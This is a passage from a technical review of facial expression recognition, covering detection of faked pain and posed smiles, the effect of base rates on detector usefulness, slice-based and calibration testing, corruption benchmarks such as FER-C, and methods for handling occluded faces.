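Since a more accurate label can't reveal mimicry, researchers have built separate detectors intended to distinguish deliberate expressions from spontaneous ones. Littlewort, Bartlett and Lee (2009), in *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions Displayed During Posed and Genuine Pain*, give the usual rationale. Deliberate facial movements start in the motor cortex, while spontaneous ones are thought to start in deeper areas of the brain. The two routes act on somewhat different muscles, and spontaneous movements tend to be smoother, more symmetrical and better synchronised.

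The simplest detectors look for action units that are supposedly hard to produce at will. The best-known candidate is unit 6, the raised cheeks of the Duchenne smile. But when Littlewort and colleagues filmed students with an arm in ice water, units 6 and 12, which together make up that smile, were among the actions that increased most. Unit 6 also increased when the students faked pain.

Timing seems more informative. *Detection of Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions of Emotion* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that spontaneous smiles are smaller than posed ones, and that their size and duration are more consistently related. Deliberate eyebrow raises are faster, larger and briefer than spontaneous ones. One detector that measured how smiles begin separated posed from spontaneous smiles with 93% accuracy. The review groups detectors by whether they use muscle movements, spatial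 patterns, skin texture or a mixture, and describes none that relies mainly on symmetry.

Accuracy as high as 93% rarely carries over to other data. A method that tracked the eyelids, cheeks and lip corners correctly classified 90% of smiles in one database, 87% in another and 75% in a third. Detectors that covered more emotions did worse. On SASE-FE, which contains equal numbers of posed and spontaneous videos of 50 people, their accuracy ranged from about 67% to 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

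Few studies have trained a detector on one database and tested it on another, although anyone who installs a detector will use it on new data. Jia and colleagues describe a detector trained on the DISFA database that reached 72.1% on another database, SPOS. By their count, SPOS has 51 posed and 147 spontaneous examples, so a program that always answered "spontaneous" would score 74%. Unless the 72.1% gives both kinds of expression equal weight, it is not evidence that the detector can tell them apart.

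A detector can also learn differences in how clips were recorded rather than differences between posed and spontaneous expressions. One study of eyebrow movements combined clips from three databases and reported an accuracy of 98.8% according to the review's text, or 90.8% according to its table. If most of the posed clips came from one database and most of the spontaneous clips from another, the detector could have relied on the lighting or the camera.

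### Faked pain in ice water

The best-known experiments on faked expressions are about pain, which people can fake to get medication or compensation. Littlewort and colleagues filmed 26 university students as they each held a forearm in water three times, for a minute each time. The first time, the water was at 20°C and the students weren't asked to act. The second time, the water was again at 20°C, but they tried to convince an expert that they were in pain. The third time, the water was at 3°C and caused real pain.

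Software scored 20 facial actions in every frame. The team then trained a second program to tell faked from real pain using 25 of the students and tested it on the remaining one, leaving out each student in turn. An early version, which summarised how strong and how variable each action was, ranked a faked clip and a real one in the right order 72% of the time. A later version, which divided the movements into separate events and measured the total intensity of each, did so 88% of the time. The team showed the same videos to 170 students without training in facial expression, who were right 49% of the time.

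The comparison between 88% and 49% is uneven. The program's figure is for a forced choice between two alternatives, one faked and one real, while the students judged each video separately. Having both to compare makes the task easier. If the program's scores for faked and real clips follow bell curves of equal width, accuracy $P$ on pairs corresponds to an accuracy on single clips of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(P)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

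where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 88% this gives about 80%, which is still far better than the students did. The sample matters more. With one pair per student, 88% means 23 correct out of 26, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 98%. The team also tried several kinds of classifier and two ways of summarising the movements on these same 26 people, which tends to inflate the best result.

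Every student in the analysis faked pain first and felt real pain afterwards, so anything else that changed during the session, such as boredom or getting used to the camera, could have helped the program tell the two apart. A second group did the conditions in the opposite order, but the team saved that group for a later paper because imitating pain one has just felt is a different task from imagining it.

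Students tended to exaggerate their expressions when faking pain. Nine of the 26 lowered their brows significantly more when faking, and none lowered them significantly more in real pain. The other 17 showed no significant difference, so a rule based on the brows alone would have missed most of the faking.

The later and more famous study appeared in *Current Biology* in 2014. University at Buffalo's *OUCH! Computer system spots fake expressions of pain better than people* (2014) reports that 205 observers took part in two experiments with videos of real ice-water pain and faked pain. Untrained observers did no better than chance, and training raised their accuracy to only 55%. The computer system, CERT, reached 85%. The most useful clue was the mouth, which fakers opened too regularly. Mueller's *Computers See Through Faked Expressions of Pain Better Than People* reports that fakers used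 the same muscles as people in real pain but moved them differently, so no single muscle gave them away.

This regularity is a little surprising, because Littlewort and colleagues had described posed movements as more variable than spontaneous ones. Both claims may be true, since a mouth could open at even intervals and still move jerkily each time. But the finding shows how hard it is to predict from general theory which cue will work. The researchers left open whether over-regularity occurs in other fake expressions.

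The 2014 result doesn't independently confirm the 2009 one, because Bartlett, Littlewort and Lee worked on both studies and both used ice water. No large independent replication seems to have superseded them. Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang still rely on these two studies in their 2026 review when they conclude that machine learning can outperform people at detecting faked pain.

### What 85% means in use

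Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients who say they are in pain, and 100 of them are faking. If the detector correctly classified 85% of the fakers and 85% of the honest patients, it would flag 85 fakers and 135 of the 900 honest patients. Only about 39% of the 220 people flagged would be faking.

In general, if a share $b$ of people fake, and the detector is right about a share $s$ of the fakers and a share $t$ of the honest people, then the share of flagged people who are faking is

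$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-t)(1-b)}$$

With $s$ and $t$ both at 0.85, the result depends almost entirely on how common faking is.

| People who fake | Share of flagged people who are faking |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 39% |
| 1 in 4 | 65% |
| 1 in 2 | 85% |

The last row corresponds to an experiment with equal numbers of real and faked videos. Few clinics or employers will see such an even split, and most won't know which row applies to them.

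The 85% is also an overall figure, and detectors with the same overall accuracy can make very different errors. If a detector correctly identified 75% of fakers and 95% of honest people, 63% of those it flagged in the clinic would be faking. If those rates were reversed, only 30% of those flagged would be faking. Anyone buying such a system needs to know both rates. For nine out of ten flagged patients to be faking, a detector that caught 85% of fakers would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1% of honest patients.

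The detector is much better at clearing people, as only 15 of the 780 patients it doesn't flag are faking. It also does far better than the trained observers would. If they were 55% accurate on both groups, about 12% of the patients they flagged would be faking, barely more than the 10% expected from flagging people at random.

Error rates may also differ between groups. Jia and colleagues describe a smile detector that was more accurate for men than for women, and another study in which the parts of the face that gave the best results differed between adults and young people. An overall false alarm rate could therefore be too low for some groups and too high for others.

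### From volunteers to people with something to gain

The students in the ice-water study faked pain for a minute because a researcher asked them to. A patient seeking compensation has more to gain and more time to prepare, and may know from experience how the pain feels. Many such patients would also exaggerate real pain rather than invent it, and an experiment that compares only wholly faked pain with unexaggerated real pain does not test for this.

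*Analyzing facial action units in children to differentiate genuine and fake pain* (Alkhouli, Al-Nerabieah and Dashash, 2023) compared action units in the real and mimicked pain expressions of 300 Syrian children aged six to nine. The children received a dental injection and then mimicked how it had felt. Unlike the students who faked first, they had a recent memory of pain to work from, but they had no reason to fool anybody.

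Motivation could make fakers easier or harder to detect. Someone with a lot at stake might be nervous and give more away, or might struggle to keep up the act through a long examination. But preparation should help the faker. Once researchers publish that fakers open their mouths too regularly, a faker can vary the rhythm or keep their mouth closed. This knowledge doesn't help ordinary patients, some of whom will naturally move in the way the detector treats as suspicious.

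The universities nevertheless suggested uses well beyond pain, including job screening and security. The experiments don't directly support any of these. Most job applicants put on a polite smile in interviews, so an employer would learn very little from even a perfect detector of posed smiles. Wiech, a pain researcher at Oxford, raised a different concern about medical use in a commentary on the 2014 study. Many patients already complain that doctors rarely look at them, and she thought watching the patient's mouth would be an odd way to start fixing this.

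### Practising in front of the camera

In a posed-expression test, each person gets one attempt and no feedback. Somebody facing a live classifier can watch the label change and keep the adjustments that help, as in a query-based attack. In 2021, a team led by the University of Cambridge launched Emojify, a website where the public can try this by pulling faces at a webcam and seeing whether the software labels them with the emotion they were aiming for. The site shows that people can get an emotion label without feeling the emotion. It doesn't provide a success rate, because visitors choose to take part and nobody records what they feel.

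People have also prepared for systems they expect to encounter. Reuters reported in January 2020 that a careers consultant in Seoul was coaching job applicants for video interviews assessed by software, and advised them to smile with their eyes instead of forcing a smile with their lips. In Facial Action Coding System terms, he was teaching them to add action unit 6 to action unit 12. The report is good evidence that applicants adapt, or at least pay for advice on how to. It doesn't show whether the coaching changed anyone's score or got anyone a job.

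None of the controlled studies described here measured how much people improve when they practise against a live classifier. Such a study would need to record each person's first attempts, let some people practise with feedback and others without it, and then retest everyone on both the familiar classifier and a new one. People would have learned to make clearer expressions if the improvement carried over to the new classifier, and only the quirks of one program if it didn't. In the second case, independent annotators could check whether the faces classified as "happy" still looked happy to them.

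## How are failures found, measured and recorded?

Overall accuracy can hide poor results on rare expressions such as fear. Testers find such failures by dividing the images into subsets, called slices, and scoring each one separately. The images in a slice have the same label, were taken under the same condition or show people from the same group.

### Confusion matrices and slices

A confusion matrix shows how often a classifier gives each output to faces with each label. This example uses invented numbers for 200 faces.

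| Annotators' label | Output "happy" | Output "surprise" | Output "fear" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 133 | 5 | 2 | 140 |
| Surprise | 4 | 34 | 2 | 40 |
| Fear | 2 | 10 | 8 | 20 |

The diagonal contains the 175 correct answers, so overall accuracy is 87.5%. Each row shows the classifier's answers for faces with the same label. Of the 20 fearful faces, it recognised only 8 (40%) and called 10 "surprise". Each column shows how often a given answer was right. The classifier answered "fear" 12 times and was right 8 times (67%). The 40% matters most to someone searching for fearful faces, and the 67% matters to someone deciding whether to act on a "fear" answer.

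A confusion matrix can point to the cause of an error. Jamróz and colleagues found that POSTER++, trained on RAF-DB and tested on AffectNet, often confused surprise with fear, as AffectNet's annotators did. When they trained it on ExpW, which contains many neutral faces, it labelled too many faces neutral. Ambiguous faces may explain the confusion between surprise and fear, but the excess neutral labels probably come from the mix of training images, which a developer can change.

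Testers can also break down results by image condition. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Fromberg, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) shrank the pictures in four datasets and ran a small classifier, HSE MobileNet, on each size. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | 16 × 16 pixels | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | Original size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CK+ | 38.94 | 76.76 | 80.53 | 79.61 | 80.53 |
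| RAF-DB | 42.28 | 62.22 | 69.07 | 70.13 | 70.98 |
| SFEW | 24.81 | 40.39 | 43.95 | 44.48 | 43.95 |
| FACES | 16.28 | 41.61 | 62.03 | 72.47 | 77.33 |

At 48 pixels, accuracy falls little or not at all on three of the datasets. On FACES, a set of posed photographs of younger, middle-aged and older adults, it falls by 15 points at 48 pixels and by 36 at 32, so the team's conclusion that pictures as small as 32 to 48 pixels cause little or no loss does not hold for FACES. Faces may fill less of the frame in those photographs, in which case face size would be a better measure than picture size.

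Fromberg and colleagues also compared groups of people in RAF-DB. They judged the classifier fair in general, but its accuracy on surprise differed between Asian faces and Black or white ones, and they found some differences by age and ethnicity for fear and disgust. Such comparisons soon run short of images. Dividing RAF-DB's 3,068 test images by seven labels, three ethnic groups and two sexes would give 42 slices averaging 73 images each, and the rarest would have far fewer. If a classifier labels 14 of 20 faces in a slice correctly, its accuracy is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%. Testing all 42 slices at the usual 5% significance level would produce about two false alarms if no real differences existed.

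Some slices require information that a dataset lacks. Web photographs seldom come with a record of the camera, so a developer who wants results by camera has to collect new pictures. Most datasets also don't record whether an expression was posed. No established method existed for identifying posed expressions, so *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) proposed one before auditing samples from AffectNet and RAF-DB.

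### Changing one factor at a time

When a classifier's results differ between two groups, the cause is unclear because their photographs may also differ in lighting, camera or expression. In a controlled test, the tester takes one face, changes one factor and compares the outputs. In one version, which software engineers call metamorphic testing, the tester states a rule, such as "a slight rotation must not change the label", and a program looks for inputs that break it. The images don't need labels because the program only compares outputs with each other. MIVIA Lab's flip-rate test uses such a rule.

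Automated tools of this kind exist for related tasks. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) uses several rules to look for faults in software that locates body joints. *Morphy* (2019) automates tests of face-identification software, using 200 portraits with 13 altered versions of each. No comparable tool for expression classifiers seems to be in general use.

The most careful test of how a single factor affects expression software varied skin colour. Two real people never make exactly the same expression, so Raina, Monares and colleagues (2022) used a modelling program to generate the faces for *Exploring Biases in Facial Expression Analysis using Synthetic Faces*. They made an African and a European face, then a light-skinned copy of the African face and a dark-skinned copy of the European one, without changing the shape of either. All the faces were male because the program's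 female faces looked less realistic.

Each face showed ten action units, one at a time. Nine were shown at six strengths, from 0% to 100%, and closed eyes at only two. This makes 56 images per face and 224 in all, so the study apparently used only one head of each shape.

The team tested three public models. One estimates the strength of action units related to pain, and its developers trained it on videos of 25 patients with shoulder pain. For each of nine action units, the team compared the model's estimates for the dark and light versions of each head, for 18 comparisons in total. To limit false alarms, they required a p-value below about 0.0027 instead of the usual 0.05.

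By that standard, skin colour changed the estimates in nine of the 18 comparisons, five on the African head and four on the European one, but neither colour did better throughout. The paper counts a tenth change, for the dropped jaw on the African head, but its p-value of 0.0035 is above the threshold. On the African head, darker skin raised the estimates for raised cheeks, a raised upper lip and pulled-up lip corners, and reduced them for lowered brows and tightened lids.

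The matched test for raised cheeks on the African head gave a t statistic of 99.48. This statistic compares the average gap with how much the gap varies, so such a high value from six pairs of images means that the gap was almost the same at every strength, including 0%, when the cheeks were not raised. The model therefore seems to have added a nearly fixed amount for darker skin, though the t statistic doesn't show how large that amount was.

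The other two models, Intel's OpenVINO model and EfficientNet-B2, were expression classifiers. Raina and colleagues report that the OpenVINO model gave the light-skinned version of the African face higher scores for both "happy" and "sad", but that skin colour made no significant difference on the European face. EfficientNet-B2 showed more bias for negative emotions than for positive ones, and its scores also changed with the shape of the face, most notably for "disgust".

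Because the study used only two heads, its results show that these models respond to skin colour but not how often this would affect real people. Single action units rarely make up a whole expression, and a higher score doesn't always change the label. The team also deliberately excluded face-detection failures. When the face detector missed a dark-skinned face or put the box in the wrong place, they reused the box from the matching light-skinned face. This kept the comparison fair, but no matching face would be available in real use. *SynPAIN* (2025), which used another set of synthetic faces, reports that the commercial program FaceReader failed on 11.4% of Black faces, compared with 2.2% of Middle Eastern, 1.0% of white and 0.8% of East Asian faces.

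### Blur, culture and the choice of dataset

Image damage may also affect some groups more than others. Freire-Obregón, Santana and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Cultural Bias in Facial Expression Recognition with Adaptive Agents*, studied this with a simulation in which ten software agents move around a grid of 25 squares. Each agent displays the expressions of one person, either a Western actor from KDEF or a Japanese woman from JAFFE, and uses its own small classifier to label its neighbours' faces. The team trains the classifiers on sharp pictures, then freezes them and increases the blur from level 0 to 4.

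On sharp images, macro F1 reached about 0.70 among KDEF agents and 0.58 among JAFFE agents. The table shows the relative loss at each blur level, where a negative number means a gain.

| Population | Blur 1 | Blur 2 | Blur 3 | Blur 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF only | −0.076 | 0.160 | 0.270 | 0.456 |
| JAFFE only | 0.072 | 0.030 | 0.252 | 0.409 |
| Five of each | 0.014 | 0.246 | 0.332 | 0.411 |

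The paper concludes that the JAFFE agents were less resistant to blur, but the table supports this only at level 1. From level 2 upwards, the KDEF agents' scores fell more. The JAFFE agents started with a lower score, which is a separate problem from sensitivity to blur.

The population with five agents of each kind gave a clearer result. Even without blur, agents scored 0.70 to 0.75 on faces from their own dataset and only about 0.50 on faces from the other. It is hard to say how much of this gap is cultural because, as Freire-Obregón and colleagues acknowledge, the two datasets also differ in resolution, lighting and the way people were asked to pose. CLIP, the general image model that produced the features, was trained mostly on Western web content and may represent Western faces better. To separate culture from photography, researchers would have to film both groups with the same camera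 and instructions.

Tests across datasets raise the same difficulty. Jamróz and colleagues trained POSTER++ on each of three datasets and tested every version on all three. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67 | 75 | 54 |
| RAF-DB | 49 | 92 | 52 |
| ExpW | 42 | 77 | 73 |

The version trained on RAF-DB lost 43 points when tested on AffectNet, where even the version trained on AffectNet reached only 67%. About 25 of those points therefore reflect a harder test, and the other 18 reflect different training data. Another classifier, DAN, fell from 76% on RAF-DB to 37% on ExpW. A version trained on ExpW scored 60% there, so 16 of the 39 points lost reflect the harder test and 23 the different training data.

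Some of the 18 points come from differences in how each dataset's creators labelled the pictures, rather than from the pictures themselves. A classifier can apply what it learned from RAF-DB perfectly and still disagree with AffectNet's annotators. A developer who wants to know how a classifier will do in a particular café should test it on pictures from that café, labelled by people who have agreed on what the labels mean.

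### Do the scores match the accuracy?

A classifier also attaches a confidence to each label, usually its highest score. It is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8, and so on for other values. To measure this, testers sort the $N$ test images into $B$ bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images $n_b$ in each bin:

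$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Suppose a classifier labels 60 images with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70% of them right, and labels 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 50% right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.16$$

This classifier is overconfident in both bins. If it had classified 70% of the 40 images correctly instead, it would have been underconfident in that bin, but the ECE would still be 0.16. A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. A program that labelled every face in RAF-DB's test set "happy" with a confidence of 0.386 would have an ECE of zero, because 38.6% of those faces are happy.

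Calibration can also vary between slices, as Wang, Li and Wang (2026) show in *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*. They tested four public video classifiers on DFEW, a collection of about 16,000 film clips, each with votes from ten annotators. The classifiers were well calibrated on clips about which the annotators agreed, but became more overconfident as disagreement grew. Ordinary training encourages this because it treats a clip with votes of 6, 2 and 2 the same as one with ten identical votes.

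Wang and colleagues trained their own classifier on the vote counts. DFEW's official split can put clips from the same film, with the same actors, in both the training and test sets, so they also made a split that keeps all the clips from a film in one set.

| Classifier | Accuracy, official split | ECE | Accuracy, films kept apart | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2D | 76.03 | 0.137 | 71.2 | 0.161 |
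| MAE-DFER | 74.43 | 0.121 | 69.9 | 0.146 |
| DFER-CLIP | 71.25 | 0.094 | 67.4 | 0.118 |
| M3DFEL | 69.25 | 0.158 | 65.3 | 0.182 |
| Wang and colleagues' | 71.8 | 0.036 | 68.0 | 0.046 |

Every classifier was about four or five percentage points less accurate on unfamiliar films, a drop that the official split would not have shown. S2D was the most accurate in both tests, but its confidence scores were much less reliable than those of Wang and colleagues' model. The public classifiers differ from that model in design as well as training, so the votes may not explain all of the improvement. In a fairer comparison, the same network trained on the proportions of votes, but not the number of votes, had an ECE of 0.052 on the official split.

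### FER-C and the label of a ruined face

The DFEW votes apply to undamaged clips. Damaged test pictures usually keep their original label, but Neo and Chen (2023), in *FER-C*, argue that the label should become less certain as the damage grows. Everyday expressions are often already mixed, and damage removes evidence, so a good classifier should become less confident.

Their benchmark applies 17 corruptions at five severities to test images from AffectNet, RAF-DB and AffWild, a video collection, so each picture has 85 damaged copies. The corruptions comprise four kinds of noise, five kinds of blur, snow, and seven digital changes such as lower contrast and JPEG compression. (The RAF-DB part is called RAF-DB-C, like MIVIA Lab's older test set, but the two are different.)

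AffectNet's annotators labelled each expression and also rated how pleasant and how intense it looked. Neo and Chen use a statistical model to estimate from these ratings how probable each label is, so a face on the border between anger and contempt gets some probability of each. They then mix these probabilities with the original label. They skip both steps for RAF-DB because it already has mixed labels from many annotators.

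The last step spreads the label more evenly as the damage grows. It uses a visibility $v$, which is 1 for an undamaged picture and falls towards 0 as the pixels differ more from the original, relative to the worst corruption in the benchmark. With $K$ possible labels, a label's probability $q$ becomes

$$q' = (1-\alpha)\,q + \frac{\alpha}{K} \qquad \text{where} \qquad \alpha = \Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)(1-v)^2$$

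For a face that is certainly angry, with eight possible labels, the formula gives "anger" a probability of 0.81 at a visibility of 0.5 and the other seven labels about 0.03 each. At zero visibility, "anger" still has 0.23 and each of the others 0.11. The formula therefore never reaches complete uncertainty, which would give all eight labels equal probability.

Neo and Chen tested five algorithms trained only on clean images. They then retrained each with a method meant to improve calibration by discouraging extreme scores. The table gives macro F1 and ECE, both in per cent, on RAF-DB.

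| Algorithm | F1, clean | F1, damaged | ECE, clean | ECE, damaged | ECE, damaged, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.6 | 55.2 | 9.86 | 23.2 | 11.1 |
| SCN | 73.4 | 58.3 | 11.7 | 25.0 | 13.3 |
| DMUE | 76.5 | 71.7 | 13.3 | 25.5 | 17.3 |
| RUL | 75.6 | 71.4 | 6.15 | 18.2 | 13.2 |
| SwinV2-T | 74.6 | 70.2 | 13.8 | 24.2 | 14.6 |

DMUE recognises expressions in damaged images best but has the worst expected calibration error (ECE) on those images. Its better recognition may come partly from its starting network, which was trained on celebrity faces, while the other algorithms started from networks trained on general pictures. Retraining lowered every algorithm's ECE on damaged images and changed F1 by at most three points.

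The sizes of these improvements are less certain than their direction. In a separate comparison in the same paper, apparently on the same damaged images, the baseline's ECE is 29.5% before retraining and 16.6% after. The clean images also kept their original labels while the damaged ones had softened labels, which may explain part of the rise in ECE from clean to damaged images.

On AffectNet, damaging the images lowered F1 by about four to six points and raised ECE by about six to nine. On AffWild, F1 was only 20% to 25% even on clean frames, and damage barely changed the baseline's ECE, which went from 33.7% to 32.7%. The people in AffWild's test frames did not appear in the training set, and their unfamiliar faces may have affected the results more than blur or noise did.

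The main objection to FER-C is that its labels come from a model. Someone had to choose the exponent of 2, the weight given to the original label and the measure of visibility. Differences between pixels are a questionable guide to what people can see. Brightening a picture changes every pixel but may leave the smile obvious, while a slight blur barely changes most pixels but can remove the creases around the eyes. Neo and Chen tried the similarity index SSIM instead and found that it suited snow better but did worse on contrast, spatter and impulse noise.

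Five experts also labelled damaged pictures, and the softened labels were generally closer to their answers than the original ones were. This supports softening in general, but it is weak evidence for the particular formula used, since many other ways of softening would probably also beat labels that express complete certainty. Comparing several formulas against a large number of new human votes would be more convincing.

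Softening the labels affects ECE less than it affects measures that compare all the scores with the target, such as negative log-likelihood, which FER-C also reports. Even with the original labels, a classifier scores better on ECE if it becomes less confident when damage causes more mistakes.

Softening also combines two kinds of doubt. An ambiguous expression in a sharp picture should probably get two labels, while a clear expression in a ruined picture should get none. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, tried to separate the two kinds of doubt using five networks trained separately on FER+. If every network splits its score between fear and surprise, the face is probably ambiguous. If some networks score fear high and others score surprise high, the picture is probably unlike the training images.

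The separation was only partial. At the highest severity, disagreement between the networks was higher for a damaged picture than for a clean one about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the measure of ambiguity also rose with damage and detected it almost as well on average, scoring 0.587 compared with 0.599 for disagreement (guessing scores 0.5). For covered faces, a single network's ordinary confidence worked better than disagreement between the five networks.

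### Keeping a failure record

Test results are more useful if a developer records each failure in the same format and repeats the test after a fix. *fAIlureNotes* (2023) offers a starting point with its taxonomy of ways computer vision can fail and ways a product might prevent each failure or recover from it. The taxonomy, based partly on older classifications of human error, covers computer vision in general, so a designer has to work out which entries apply to facial expression classifiers.

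The record below has ten fields. The last column gives their values for a result Inoshita and Ueno report for a single network on FER+.

| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input condition | The damage, covering or alteration | Damaged pictures, apparently averaged over noise, blur, a covered centre, brightness and pixelation |
| Severity | A level that others can reproduce | 5 out of 5 |
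| Expected output | The correct label and who decided it | Majority label from ten annotators, who saw the undamaged picture |
| Actual output | What the classifier answered | A wrong label for 39% of pictures; no breakdown by label |
| Confidence | Scores on the wrong answers, or ECE | ECE 0.269; average confidence at most 0.88, with accuracy of 0.61 |
| Frequency | Errors per 1,000 images, and how common the condition is in use | 392 errors, against 149 on clean pictures; frequency in use unknown |
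| Affected group | Whose faces fail more often | Not reported |
| Consequence | What happens if somebody relies on the output | Wrong labels may pass a confidence check |
| Remedy | The change made | Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant |
| Retest | The same test after the change | ECE 0.151; the labels, and so the 392 errors, stay the same |

The remedy made the network's confidence scores more accurate but corrected none of its wrong labels. A record with only one box for "fixed" would not show that difference. The blank entries are also useful because they show what remains untested. Before using this network in a product, a developer would need to test each kind of image damage separately and find out whose faces the network mislabels.

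The expected output field needs the most care. If it contains the annotators' label, the record is about whether the classifier named the expression correctly, not what the person felt. If a shop manager takes a correctly labelled polite smile as proof that the customer is pleased, the failure belongs under "consequence", with a note that nobody asked the customer whether they were pleased.

There seems to be no shared catalogue of failures for expression classifiers. General collections such as the AI Incident Database gather reports, mostly from the news, of harm involving all kinds of AI system. A news story can show that somebody lost a job or was wrongly accused, but it rarely includes the severity of the blur, the classifier's confidence or the result of a retest. Benchmark papers include some of those details but seldom cover what happened to anyone as a result. A developer who wants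 both kinds of information has to combine the two sources, and other developers can't learn from the combined record unless that developer publishes it.

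## What makes a classifier more robust, and at what cost?

Temperature scaling changes a network's confidence but not its labels. To get more labels right, a developer has to change the training, the network or which images it labels. Each change helps with some failures but does little for others, and it may increase computing time, lower accuracy on clean images or leave some faces unlabeled.

### Varied training images and anti-aliasing filters

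The oldest way to help a classifier handle damaged images is augmentation, which means altering the training images to make them more varied. In its 2022 experiments, MIVIA Lab used an automated version called AutoAugment. A search program combines 16 operations, such as rotating the picture, changing its contrast or cutting out a patch, and keeps the 25 combinations that work best for the dataset. The lab had to run a new search for RAF-DB, because combinations that suit one dataset often don't suit another.

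Anti-aliasing filters address a different failure, in which the label changes when the face moves slightly. A network shrinks the picture several times internally by keeping only some of its values. Suppose a row of values runs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the network keeps every second one. It gets all zeros, but if the face shifts by one pixel, it gets all ones. A filter that first mixes each value with its neighbours, using weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, turns the whole row into 0.5, so the network gets the same values before and after the shift.

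The lab tried both remedies on the networks it had tested with RAF-DB-C and RAF-DB-P. The table shows the results for DenseNet. The unmodified network scores 1, and lower scores are better.

| Change to DenseNet | Corruption error | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 0.910 | No improvement |
| Anti-aliasing filter | 0.934 | 0.850 |
| Both | 0.887 | 0.894 |

With both changes, DenseNet made fewer errors on damaged images than ARM, the most accurate network on clean ones. Its error on clean images was still higher, at 13.59% compared with ARM's 8.05%. The changes helped least with blur, which had originally been the most harmful type of damage.

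With both changes, Xception's flip rate was 1.576, which the lab describes as a loss of stability. The lab suggests that Xception became less stable because it needs larger inputs than RAF-DB's small pictures. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the lab gives DenseNet's 0.887 relative to the unmodified DenseNet in one place and to VGG in another. If Xception's 1.576 were also relative to VGG, it would be an improvement on the unmodified Xception's 1.789.

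None of the modified networks beat the plain VGG network on both robustness and stability. DenseNet was also the slowest, at up to 35 milliseconds per image on the lab's hardware, while VGG took less than 10. These results are for older networks, so the same filter may not help POSTER++.

Augmentation can also imitate the expected damage, but the imitation has to resemble the images the classifier will receive in use. Georgescu and Ionescu regained much of their lost accuracy by training on half-covered faces. Ortmann and colleagues drew black boxes over the eyes in training images, but this gave no benefit on people wearing real headsets.

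### Using the visible parts of a covered face

One way to handle covered faces is to give the visible regions more weight. *Occluded Facial Expression Recognition using Self supervised Learning* (2022) describes an early design that selects 24 patches of the face and scores each by how visible it is. The network multiplies each patch's features by its score before combining them, so a hand over the mouth contributes little to the label. But the program needs facial landmarks to place the patches, and it may not find them on a covered face. Even when it does, weighting the patches can't recover the evidence that the covering hides.

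Another approach is to rebuild the hidden part. Lee, Lee and Yoo (2023), in *Latent-OFER*, do this in three steps.

1. The program divides the picture into patches and converts each into a list of numbers. During training it sees only uncovered faces, and learns to map their patches close to a central point $c$. A new patch $x$ counts as covered if its mapped position $\Phi(x)$ is further from that point than a set radius $R$:

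$$\lVert \Phi(x) - c \rVert > R$$

2. A second network fills in the covered patches. To add detail, it mixes three sources: the patch just rebuilt, the most similar visible patch, and the patch in the mirror-image position on the other side of the face. The more closely a source resembles the network's first rough attempt, the more weight it gets.
3. A classifier combines features of the rebuilt face with features from the patches that matter most for the expression.

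Because the detector learns only what bare skin looks like, it can flag objects that were not in its training data. In Lee and colleagues' test, it classified 98.3% of patches correctly. Of the patches it marked as covered, 94.1% actually were, so about one in 17 was visible skin that the program would then replace.

Reconstructing a hidden part of the face works best when the visible part indicates what is missing. If a cup hides the left corner of a smile, the right corner shows what is probably there, but a surgical mask hides both. Mirroring the visible side may also introduce errors, for example by turning a one-sided smirk into a full smile. *OFER* (2024) makes the uncertainty explicit by producing several different expressions for the same hidden region, all consistent with the visible part. If a program fills in only one of them, the classifier processes that guess as if it were part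 of the original image.

Zhai and colleagues report that Latent-OFER reaches 89.60% on the ordinary RAF-DB test set, below the 92% of the best general classifiers. Their own 2025 model takes a third approach, in which a separate network marks which part of the face each pixel belongs to and another finds the landmarks. The classifier uses both maps to tell a mouth from a hand in front of it. Training also includes a penalty that lowers the score of the highest-scoring wrong label.

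The next table shows accuracy on RAF-DB, in per cent, when artificial patches cover part of the face.

| Classifier | No patch | 10% covered | 20% | 30% | Points lost at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues' | 92.28 | 90.51 | 87.87 | 84.02 | 8.26 |
| POSTER++ | 92.21 | 89.52 | 86.95 | 82.16 | 10.05 |
| Face2Exp | 88.54 | 88.12 | 84.31 | 80.77 | 7.77 |
| EfficientFace | 88.36 | 87.93 | 84.79 | 80.93 | 7.43 |

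Zhai and colleagues' model is the most accurate at every level. EfficientFace and Face2Exp start with lower accuracy but lose less of it, so the paper's claim that Zhai and colleagues' model has the smallest drop is wrong. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy dropped faster when they covered the areas the classifier relied on most than when they covered patches at random.

On RAF-DB's naturally covered faces, the new model classifies only about five more pictures correctly than POSTER++, but its map of face parts clearly helps. Removing the map lowers accuracy by 0.13 percentage points on the whole test set and by 2.31 points, or about 17 pictures, on the covered faces, where the model would then do worse than POSTER++.

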